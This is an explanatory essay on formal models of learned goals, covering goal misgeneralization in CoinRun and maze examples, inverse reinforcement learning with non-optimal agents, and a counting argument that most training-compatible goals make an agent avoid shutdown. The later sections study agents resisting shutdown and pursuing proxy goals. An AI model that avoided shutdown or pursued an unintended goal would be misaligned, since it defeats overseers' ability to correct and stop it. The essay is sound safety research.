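# Optimal learners and partially trained networks in formal models of learned goals

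## What a formal goal model assumes about training

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by reward. The system acts, a program scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The people who write the scoring program usually have a goal in mind, and they hope the trained system will pursue it even where its behaviour isn't scored. AI safety researchers have built mathematical models of when the system fails to do so. They use these models to work out which goals a system could have learned, given its behaviour in training, and what it would do in a new situation under each of those goals.

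Formal models of learned goals usually assume that training fully succeeded, so that the system's behaviour is the best possible under the training reward or some other reward that the theorist attributes to it. This optimality assumption is convenient because each action the system takes then rules out every goal under which a different action would have been better. Actual neural networks rarely satisfy it, because training stops when the budget runs out, the network may be too small for the task, and the algorithm often optimises a quantity slightly different from the reward.

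### A mouse in a maze

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a mouse is at the entrance of a small maze. Two corridors lead from the entrance to the top-left corner, one four steps long and the other six. Once the mouse has picked a corridor, it walks to the corner and stays there. A reward function scores states or actions. Here the reward is 1 when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The probability p of taking the short corridor determines this mouse's whole policy.

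The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the cheese in the corner and γ = 0.9, the short corridor gives a return of 0.9³ = 0.729 and the long one 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. A policy's regret is the return of the best possible policy minus its own return. A mouse that takes the short corridor nine times in ten has an expected return of about 0.715 and a regret of about 0.014. Its policy is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, for any tolerance ε of 0.014 or more, though not optimal.

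*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) also uses a cheese maze. It calls each layout a level and describes training and deployment as two probability distributions over levels. Suppose a second level has the cheese partway down the long corridor, three steps from the entrance. The best return there is 0.9² = 0.81, and a mouse that always takes the short corridor gets nothing, so its regret is 0.81. If the training distribution contains only the first level, the same mouse is optimal in training. "Reach the corner" is then a proxy goal, because it requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The second level is a distinguishing situation, where pursuing the proxy optimally is suboptimal for the intended goal.

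In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy from its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers w. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual gradient update, which is to play some episodes, weight each action by the reward that came after it, and shift the parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. Each update changes w to w + η∇J(w), where J is the expected return and η is a small step size. A checkpoint is a copy of the network after some number of updates.

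If the mouse has one parameter, w, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the slope of its expected return with respect to w is about 0.139 × p(1 − p). That is 0.035 at p = 0.5 and 0.0014 at p = 0.99, so the updates shrink as the policy improves. Because p equals 1 only when w is infinite, no checkpoint is exactly optimal, even in a maze with a single decision.

### The coin at the end of the level

The experiment that recurs in later models uses CoinRun, a platform video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so training can use as many as it needs.

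Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took a later version of the game, in which the coin pays 10, and always placed the coin against a wall at the right-hand end. They trained a network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The network still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The recordings in *CoinRun videos* show such episodes running until time is up, with zero reward. (A small share of training levels with a moved coin makes the failure much rarer.)

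The network was trained on one reward, but its two outputs fit different goals. Its policy fits "move right", while its critic, an estimate of future reward that guides the policy's training, fits "get to the wall". The critic gave high values near the end of the level whether or not a coin was in view. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the policy continued through it in all 114 cases where it got there, even though the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall.

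Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a policy trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Two papers from 2022 define it precisely, in different ways. In one, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a policy's behaviour. The "agent" explanation averages, over many possible reward functions, the probability that something pursuing that reward would move as the policy did. The "device" explanation averages over fixed rules that map inputs to actions without any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation gives its movements the higher probability. In a gridworld check, they let the hypothetical agents make random moves at every possible rate of error. The probability that the movements were an agent's was 0.9999 when they led reliably to the goal's old location, and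 0.0674 when they followed a memorized route and were random off it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition meant to also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The capability condition, which is not in the definition of Langosco and colleagues, excludes models that could not have done the intended task.

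Neither definition requires the policy to be optimal in training. Shah and colleagues require only that the model "perform well", and one of their examples depends on the difference between performing well and performing optimally. They trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chase it and shields protect it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. Training rewarded the agent for apples and not for shields, but a policy that overvalued shields lost too little reward in 25 steps for training to remove the habit.

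### Where the optimum enters

To prove something about learned goals, a theorist needs a stronger assumption than that the policy performs well. Theorists usually argue in two steps. They first infer that a policy trained on a reward R maximizes R on the training data. They then infer that the policy's goal is one of those that agree with R on that data. The policy's behavior in a new situation depends on which of these goals it has.

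In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) model training as an algorithm f that "produces an optimal policy" on the training data for whatever reward it receives. They define the training-compatible goals as all reward functions for which the trained agent's action is the best one available in every state visited in training. For CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent has learned some goal and that this goal is drawn at random from the set.

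The two steps make different assumptions about optimality. The first assumes that the agent's actions are optimal for the training reward, and only this guarantees that the set of goals includes the intended one. If the network mistimes one jump in one training state, that action is not optimal for the coin reward, so under a strict reading of the definition, the coin reward is not in the set. The second step assumes that the agent's actions are optimal for its own goal, whatever that is.

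*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to train a system to report honestly what it believes, builds the assumption into its definition of goal misgeneralization. The paper calls an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal under every one of them. An agent goal misgeneralizes if it is robustly capable for the training objective on all training distributions, but on new distributions is robustly capable for some other objective and does very badly on the original. The paper also proves a lemma about two objectives that have exactly the same optimal policies on every training distribution but diverge substantially elsewhere. If the training method may return any robustly capable agent, it may return one that switches to the wrong objective outside training.

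Read strictly, this definition excludes the experiments that gave the phenomenon its name. A CoinRun network that dies on a few training levels is not robustly capable on its training distribution, so nothing it does later can count as an example of the phenomenon. Friedl and colleagues are most naturally read as describing an ideal case that real networks approach. The lemma does not establish how much of its result holds for networks that only approach that case.

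Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, uses a different optimum. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned, roughly, if flawlessly pursuing the goal visible in its behaviour would lead to nothing people judge to be bad. Hubinger explains that the limit requires optimal performance on every data point the model ever encounters, in deployment as well as in training.

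In CoinRun, a policy that always runs right can be optimal on levels where the coin sits at the right-hand end, which is all that Krakovna and Kramar's first step requires. But it is far from optimal in Hubinger's limit, which includes the levels where the coin has been moved. Hubinger's definition also implies that if an objective is outer aligned but the trained model is not intent aligned, the model must have missed the optimum somewhere. Goal misgeneralization under a good reward therefore always means that the model falls short of the ideal limit, even if it is optimal in training.

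### Four ways to miss the optimum

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the gap between a learned predictor and the best possible one into three parts. They were writing about prediction from a fixed set of examples, but the split carries over to policies if expected return takes the place of prediction error. Let π* be the best policy of any kind, π_F the best one that the network can express, π_n the one with the highest return on the n levels in the training set, and π̂ the one that training delivers. With J measured over the whole distribution from which the levels come,

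J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_F)] + [J(π_F) − J(π_n)] + [J(π_n) − J(π̂)].

The left-hand side is the regret. The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises when the network's class of policies contains no optimal policy. *Understanding RL Vision*, a close study of one CoinRun network trained for about 2 billion time steps, gives an example. The network failed about one level in 200, often because it had no memory and chose each action from the current image alone. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, and by the time the saw reappeared it was too late to avoid it. More training on the same images cannot give such a network a memory of earlier ones. Theorists often set this bracket to zero. Elliott and colleagues stress that trained agents are "not necessarily optimal", but they assume in their proofs that the network's class of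 policies contains an optimal one.

The second bracket is the estimation error, which comes from finite data. The best policy for the training levels may not be the best for the distribution they were drawn from. The third bracket is the optimization error, which remains because the algorithm stopped before reaching the optimum. The mouse with one parameter always has some optimization error. Bottou and Bousquet point out that stopping long before convergence can be sensible, since the training set only approximates what the designer cares about.

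Their split assumes that the algorithm is optimizing the right quantity, even if imperfectly. In reinforcement learning it often optimizes a slightly different one. Langosco and colleagues, for example, used a discount factor of 0.999 and added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, which rewards the network for keeping its action probabilities spread out. The mouse with the cheese in the corner shows the effect of these two settings. If the two corridors differ in return by Δ, the bonus has weight k, and the mouse takes the shorter corridor with probability p, the sum of return and bonus is highest when p/(1 − p) = e^(Δ/k). At γ = 0.999 the two extra steps in the long corridor lower the return by only about 0.002, so p is near 0.55, and a mouse that optimizes this objective perfectly takes the long corridor 45 times in 100. At γ = 0.9, with the same bonus, it would do so about once in a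 million. CoinRun has a different scale of rewards, so the example illustrates the mechanism but gives little indication of the size of the effect in that experiment.

*Understanding RL Vision* also has figures that show the different sources of shortfall. One network, trained on 100 levels, completed 99.96% of those levels and 61.81% of unseen ones. Another, trained on 100,000 levels, completed 99.57% and 99.25%. The first network is closer to the optimum of its own training set but performs much worse on unseen levels, where nearly all of its 38-point shortfall is estimation error. The second falls 0.75 points short of full completion on unseen levels. About 0.32 of that is the difference between seen and unseen levels. The other 0.43 is also present on its training levels and combines the effects of the lack of memory, unfinished optimization and the random sampling of actions, which completion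 rates alone cannot separate. The comparison also shows that "optimal on the training data" is ambiguous unless the data are specified as either the finite set of levels or the distribution behind it.

### Falling short and aiming elsewhere

All four sources concern how much reward a policy gets. Krakovna and Kramar, citing a 2022 essay by the researcher Alex Turner, mention as a caveat the separate claim that reward is not what the policy aims at. This claim is easy to confuse with the claim that training is imperfect.

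A mouse's regret does not determine its goal. A mouse that always takes the short corridor has zero regret in the first level, but this doesn't show whether it is after the cheese, the corner, reward itself, or nothing at all. Eliminating all four kinds of shortfall on that level would not answer the question. A mouse can also have the intended goal and positive regret, for example if it heads for the cheese wherever the cheese is but loses return by hesitating at the entrance.

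A limit on training can affect which goal a network learns, as well as how well the network pursues it. Langosco and colleagues, drawing on 2010 work by Singh and co-authors, note that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. A proxy may be simpler than the intended goal, or it may give reward more often, as moving right does in a game whose only coin is at the end.

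## Inferring a goal from an agent that is not optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, given an assumed rule for how the agent turns rewards into actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the formal problem for agents that behave optimally. Later researchers weakened that assumption, mostly because they wanted to learn from people, who make mistakes. Their results also apply to partially trained networks, because the mathematics requires only a policy, wherever it came from.

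### What three kinds of agent reveal

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls the assumed rule a behavioural model and analyses the three that most algorithms use. A three-armed bandit illustrates what an observer can learn under each model. The agent repeatedly pulls one of three levers, or arms, which give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. There is only one state, so a policy is three probabilities, one for each arm.

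The optimality model assumes that the agent takes only actions with the highest attainable return. In the bandit, the agent always pulls the first arm, so the observer learns that neither of the other arms gives a higher return. The same behaviour would be optimal if the arms returned 1, 0 and 0.9, or if all three returned 1.

A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are exponentially rarer than cheap ones. It takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking a and behaving optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 5, the agent pulls the three arms 62.0%, 37.6% and 0.4% of the time. The observer can invert the formula:

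R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) ln(p(a)/p(b)).

An observer who knows β can recover the payoffs up to an added constant. Without β, the observer can recover them only up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, but can still tell that the second arm's payoff is nine tenths of the way from the lowest payoff to the highest.

A maximum causal entropy agent maximizes its return plus α times the entropy of its choices at each step. The mouse with an entropy bonus was such an agent with a single decision to make. In the bandit, the model is the same as Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/α. In longer tasks the two differ, because the maximum causal entropy agent takes its own later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss. A maximum causal entropy agent can therefore take a suboptimal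 action more often than the optimal one, which a Boltzmann-rational agent never does.

The two noisy agents reveal more than the perfect one because their errors follow a known rule. The perfect agent never pulls the second or third arm, so its choices don't show how those two arms compare.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Even when the behavioural model is exactly right, more than one reward function fits the behaviour. Ng and Russell characterized the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh's lecture on their paper, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. If V is the expected return from each state under the policy, the policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads on average to next states with at least as high a V as any other action does. A reward of zero everywhere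 makes V zero everywhere, so it always meets this condition. Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goals rest on the same idea, restricted to the states in the training data.

Potential shaping is another source of ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Along any path, the potential added on one step cancels with the potential subtracted on the next, so the total return from a given starting state changes by the same amount for every policy.

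For example, in the maze with the cheese in the corner, suppose Φ is 4 in the five cells of the long corridor and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the mouse now gets 3.6 for entering the long corridor, loses 0.4 on each of the four steps along it, and loses 4 on the way out. After discounting, these amounts sum to zero, so both corridors return what they did before. The mouse still prefers the short corridor, even though its reward function now seems to describe an animal that likes entering the long one.

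Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a maximum-entropy policy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their result as a recipe. Pick any function v of the state, and there is a reward for which the observed policy π is the best one and v is its value function. That reward is

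r(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The first term comes from the behaviour, and the other two are potential shaping with Φ = −v. Cao and colleagues also showed that an observer can remove this freedom and recover the reward up to a constant by seeing the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not different enough. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, the changed reward fits both sets of observations as well as the original.

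Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the state that an action leads to, which adds another ambiguity. Shifting reward among an action's possible outcomes leaves the policy unchanged if the average reward stays the same, and so does changing the reward for outcomes that never happen. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy exactly when they differ only by such changes and potential shaping. None of these changes affects how the rewards rank policies in the environment where the observer watched the agent. In that environment, the observer can therefore infer the full ranking of policies under either noisy model, but usually only the best policies under the optimality model.

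In a different environment, these harmless ambiguities can cause the largest possible error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. If the transition probabilities change at all, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs at distance 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor γ changes, in any environment where actions make a difference. In the mouse example, if γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the bonuses and penalties in the long corridor no longer cancel, and the long corridor returns 0.719 against 0.705 for the short one. An observer who had settled on the shaped reward would now predict the wrong corridor. A smaller change in γ has the same effect if the potential is larger.

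Goal misgeneralization arises in new situations, where the guarantee for the original environment is of limited use. These theorems hold for agents that fit the behavioural model perfectly, so they do not depend on any failure of training.

### How wrong the model can be

A network in training fits none of the three models exactly. Take a learner that keeps one adjustable number θ for each arm of the bandit, called a logit, and pulls arm a with probability p_a proportional to exp(θ_a). Policy gradient moves the logits along the slope of the expected payoff J, which for this learner is

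∂J/∂θ_a = p_a (R_a − J).

Suppose the learner starts by pulling all arms equally often. Then J is 0.633 and every p_a is one third, so the first update makes the logits proportional to 0.367, 0.267 and −0.633, which are the payoffs minus their average. An observer who assumes the learner is Boltzmann-rational will recover the rewards correctly up to scale, even though the learner has barely begun to improve. But the observer must know the policy precisely. With a step size of 0.1, the first two logits differ by only 0.0033 after one update, and someone who saw only the pulls would need about half a million of them to reduce the sampling error to that size.

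The Boltzmann reading gets worse as the learner improves. After 50 exact updates with that step size, the learner pulls the arms about 48%, 38% and 13% of the time, and the reading puts the second arm at 0.82 on a scale from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best. After 250 updates, the shares are 77%, 20% and 3%, and the reading is 0.60. It keeps falling towards 0 as the policy converges, so the second arm eventually looks almost as bad as the third. This method therefore recovers little more about the goal from a nearly optimal checkpoint than from an optimal policy.

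Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for how far an agent may depart from the assumed model. Suppose the observer uses the Boltzmann model and only needs to infer a reward with the right optimal policies. The inference works if and only if the agent, whatever its reward, takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the optimal actions most often. The learner that started from equal probabilities meets this condition after any number of these small updates.

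An observer who uses the Boltzmann model and wants a reward that ranks all policies correctly can be wrong only about the value of β. The learner after 250 updates does not meet this condition. Always pulling the second arm gives a true average reward of 0.9, while pulling the first arm four times in five and the third arm otherwise gives 0.8. The recovered reward puts the second arm at 0.60, so it ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Similarly, an observer who uses the maximum-entropy model can be wrong only about the value of α.

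In the version of the optimality model that Skalse and Abate analyse, an agent takes every optimal action some of the time and never takes any other. A softmax policy gives every arm some probability, so an observer who applied this model literally would conclude that all three arms give the same reward.

If the same learner starts with a 98% probability of choosing the second arm and 1% for each of the others, its most frequent action is not the best one, which violates even the weakest of these conditions. Under the Boltzmann interpretation, it appears to prefer the second arm and to value the first and third equally. The learner eventually moves to the first arm, but this takes a long time, and until then its behaviour reflects its starting policy more than its rewards. The same mistake is possible with the many networks that begin reinforcement learning from a policy already shaped by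 earlier training.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no behavioural model of the usual kind can guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale. An error of 0.5 is close to no agreement. A developer can look up the discount factor used in training, but has no such record of how far ahead the network plans toward whatever goal it has learned.

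They prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, some pairs of very different rewards produce nearly identical policies. For example, with β = 1, an agent with payoffs of 0.001, 0.0009 and 0 pulls the three arms almost equally often, and so does an agent with payoffs of −0.001, −0.0009 and 0.

All of these are worst-case results. Skalse and Abate note that their proof for small errors in the policy relies on reward functions very close to zero, which an observer could reasonably exclude. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. A roughly correct model may therefore often be good enough, but an observer would have to check each case.

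### When the observer must guess the planner too

All of this assumes that the observer has some behavioural model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer can infer without one. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), in which R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's competence and biases. The observer knows the agent's policy perfectly and wants to infer p and R from it.

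Without assumptions about the planner, the policy does not constrain the reward. For any reward function, at least one planner produces the observed behaviour, namely the planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy. The learner that chooses the second arm 98% of the time could be a competent agent with a higher reward for the second arm, a slow learner with a higher reward for the first, or an agent that perversely chooses the arm with the lower reward. Observing an optimal agent in many environments narrows down its reward, but for an agent of unknown rationality, more environments need not help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an existing theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an assistant acting on the agent's behalf follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

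The natural repair is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and they argue that this preference picks out the wrong pairs. Any pair that fits the behaviour yields the policy π in one short step, by applying p to R. From π, a few more lines of code give three degenerate explanations:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere
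- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

All three are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. A fourth trick works on any pair (p, R). Let −p be the planner that applies p to the negative of whatever reward it receives. Then (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R). Its program is longer by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes an agent's reward from its exact opposite.

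The argument is complete only if the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of every bias, that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that centuries of attempts to find a simple rule have failed.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the case. The reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, if the alternatives are longer. If a person's actions come from a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for those actions may contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they have to compute the same policy and then express it as a different planner and reward. The argument would also seem to rule out relying on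 simplicity in physics, since one could "explain" the history of the universe by empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event. Yet physicists rely on simplicity with great success.

A fair answer to the comparison with physics is that a physicist who wants predictions can use any law and initial conditions that give the right events, whereas someone who wants to know an agent's goal needs the split itself to be right. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up essay, makes the related point that people attribute preferences in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting behaviour. The negated pair also remains a problem, though a weaker one. Even if the true pair is the simplest, a simplicity prior favours it over its opposite only by as much as the minus signs add to the program's length in the chosen language.

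Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must make assumptions about planners or rewards that cannot be learned from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. One way to assume less is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and co-authors tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

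An observer is better placed to infer the goal of a trained network than that of a person, because they can run the network in any situation they can construct and may also know how it learned. If they know the learning algorithm, they can restrict how a reward could turn into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann say the observer needs this kind of assumption.

### Watching the agent learn

The learner at 98% on the second arm shows how much this assumption can add. Its first update changes the three logits in proportion to 0.00108, 0.00784 and −0.00892. The second arm gains the most and the probability of the first arm falls slightly, so an observer who only watched which action became more common would again pick the wrong arm as the best. But under the update rule, each change equals p_a(R_a − J) times the step size. Dividing by the probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 gives 0.108, 0.008 and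 −0.892, which are the true payoffs minus a constant. Two successive policies therefore reveal the whole reward up to that constant, while the first policy alone is misleading and the final optimal policy shows only which arm is best.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, introduced this version of the problem, in which the observer watches an agent that is still improving. They built their methods on a learning rule called entropy-regularized policy iteration. Under this rule, the agent works out the value Q₁(s, a) of each action under its current policy π₁, with an entropy bonus of weight α, and then switches to a new policy π₂(a|s) proportional to exp(Q₁(s, a)/α). The logarithm of the new policy therefore reveals Q₁ up to a term that depends only on the state. Substituting this into the equation that defines Q₁ gives the reward:

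r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)(s′)], up to potential shaping.

KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here at the next state s′. The observer can calculate the right-hand side from the two policies and the transition probabilities, and neither policy has to be close to optimal.

Jacq and colleagues tested the approach on agents that used various reinforcement learning algorithms, in tasks with discrete or continuous actions. An agent they trained on the recovered reward could outperform the one they had observed. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extended the method to several agents learning together, and the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

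The result still depends on the observer using the right learning rule. Under policy iteration, one update in the bandit would make the agent prefer the first arm, whatever its starting policy. A gradient learner's policy changes only slightly at each update. If the observer applied the formula above to two consecutive policies of the learner at 98%, the second policy would still be concentrated on the second arm, and the observer would conclude that the learner prefers that arm.

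*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes a set-up that suits neural networks better. The observer sees the policy's parameters θ₁, θ₂, … at successive times, with a set of episodes for each, and looks for the reward function that explains every change from one to the next. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the expected return and its gradient are both linear in the weights. Each update then gives the observer one linear equation in the weights for each network parameter. A learner also gets into situations that an expert avoids, which gives evidence about rewards that an optimal policy would never encounter.

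In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how much an observer can infer with weaker assumptions. They first assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall per step goes to zero. In that case the observer can do well by guessing that the learner's latest action is the best one. It can't reliably learn anything else, because a learner that plays one action from the start has no regret under any reward that makes this action the best. They then assume that the learner is Boltzmann-rational with respect to its current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates converge to the truth. The observer can then count how often the learner has taken each action and invert the Boltzmann formula. If the learner's estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as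 one over the square root of time.

The observer can recover the full reward because the second learner never stops making mistakes. The bound on the observer's error grows as the rarest action gets rarer. For the agent with β = 5, which pulls the third arm 0.4% of the time, this multiplies the bound by about 240.

### What saved checkpoints would add

Developers routinely save checkpoints, so they already have much of what these methods require. The observer would also need the exact update rule, including the entropy bonus, any limits on the size of updates, and the optimizer's momentum from earlier steps. It would need the training episodes, or a simulator that can generate similar ones. Finally, it would need a list of candidate rewards or reward features, because the equations can only compare candidates on that list.

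The spacing between checkpoints also matters. Saved checkpoints are often thousands of updates apart, and the change between them is the sum of many gradients, each taken at a slightly different policy. The observer would have to repeat that stretch of training under each candidate reward and compare the results. Behaviour alone is a poor substitute for the weights. With a step size of 0.1, the first update of the learner at 98% changes the probability of the first arm by less than one part in a thousand. An observer who saw only the pulls would need more than 200 million of them at each checkpoint to detect this change.

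Even a perfect inference of this kind would recover only the training reward, which drove the updates. That would help an outside auditor who had the checkpoints but not the scoring program. The developer already knows the training reward and wants to know which goal the network has learned from it. In the CoinRun experiment, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the wall would have produced the same updates on every training level, so this method could not tell them apart with any number of checkpoints from that run. To find out whether a given checkpoint pursues the coin or the wall, the observer has to run it on levels where the coin is somewhere else, and then needs a behavioural model for that checkpoint to interpret what it does.

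## Goals consistent with the rewards seen in training

An observer can find out whether a CoinRun network pursues the coin or the wall by moving the coin. Other situations are harder to stage, such as a capable system's first real chance to stop its operators from switching it off. Krakovna and Kramar try to predict what a trained agent would do in such a situation from its training alone. They consider every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received and count how many of those goals favour staying on.

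### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

In the model, a goal is a list of numbers giving the reward for each state. The agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal, meaning any goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. The goal it learns may differ from the training reward.

The agent then enters a state it never visited in training. One action leads to a shutdown state, which gives its reward once and ends the episode. The other actions lead elsewhere. All rewards are zero or positive. Some of the other states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them forever and collect the reward each time.

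For example, suppose the agent can either shut down or enter one of four rooms and stay there, and that γ = 0.9. A room that gives a reward of r per step is worth r(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10r, while a shutdown state with reward r is worth only r. If the reward is 30 for shutdown and 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 for the rooms, the best room is worth 20, so the agent shuts down. If the 30 is swapped with the reward of any one room, that room is worth 300 and shutdown at most 2, so the agent stays on. The four possible swaps give different lists of rewards, so every goal that favours shutdown yields four that do not. Of the 120 ways to distribute these five numbers over the five states, the agent shuts down in the 24 that put the 30 on shutdown and stays on in the other 96.

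Krakovna and Kramar prove the general version. For each recurrent state, let V be the discounted number of visits that the agent can expect if it goes there and keeps coming back. (For each of the four rooms, V is 10.) If V is above 1 and shutdown is the best choice, then the shutdown state must have a higher reward than the recurrent state, and if the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is no longer the best choice. A counting theorem in Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* then implies that if V is above 1 for n recurrent states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each set of goals that are permutations of one another avoid shutdown.

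With four rooms, the minimum is 4/5. If the largest reward is 15 instead of 30, the room with reward 2 is worth more than shutdown even before any swap, and the agent stays on in all 120 cases. The discount factor determines which states count towards n. A state that the agent first reaches after ten steps and can revisit every ten steps has a V of 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 9.6 at γ = 0.99, so it counts only at the higher γ.

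### What the count takes from training

The count requires the agent to take the best action for its goal in the new state. Optimality in training is used only to define the compatible goals, and it contributes little. Krakovna and Kramar argue that a swap cannot make a compatible goal incompatible, because it changes rewards only in states that the agent never visited. The same argument would apply to a looser set of goals that allowed for some regret in training. It would even apply with no training data, since an agent with a goal drawn uniformly from all possible lists would also avoid shutdown in at least four cases out of five.

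The new list is compatible only if the agent could not have walked into any of the rooms from a training state. If it could have, a reward of 30 per step in that room would make its training behaviour a mistake. Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume only the reverse separation, that the agent can't get from the new state back to any training state. Both conditions hold in CoinRun, because no sequence of moves leads from a level with the coin at the end to a level with the coin somewhere else.

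The argument depends much more on the uniform draw. Taken literally, a uniform draw over infinitely many lists of real numbers isn't well defined, but the argument requires only that swapping the rewards of two unvisited states leaves a goal's probability unchanged. Training might easily violate this condition. If a network tends to extend what it learned to states that look similar, and shutdown looks like the end of a completed task, goals that put a high reward on shutdown could be much more likely than their swapped versions.

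The conclusion is also narrower than the term "power-seeking" suggests. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that theorems of this kind establish that agents keep options open or avoid shutdown, and that concluding they would disempower people requires a further argument. In the example, the agent avoids shutdown just by walking into a room, and nobody is trying to stop it.

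### A mouse that went to the corner

Krakovna and Kramar took the words "probable" and "predictive" in their title from Rohin Shah, who proposed in 2023 that a useful definition of an AI system's "objective" should be both. A definition is probable if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense. It is predictive if someone who knows that a system has such an objective, and has seen its behaviour on limited training data, can predict important aspects of what it will do in new situations. Shah did not know of any definition that clearly met both conditions.

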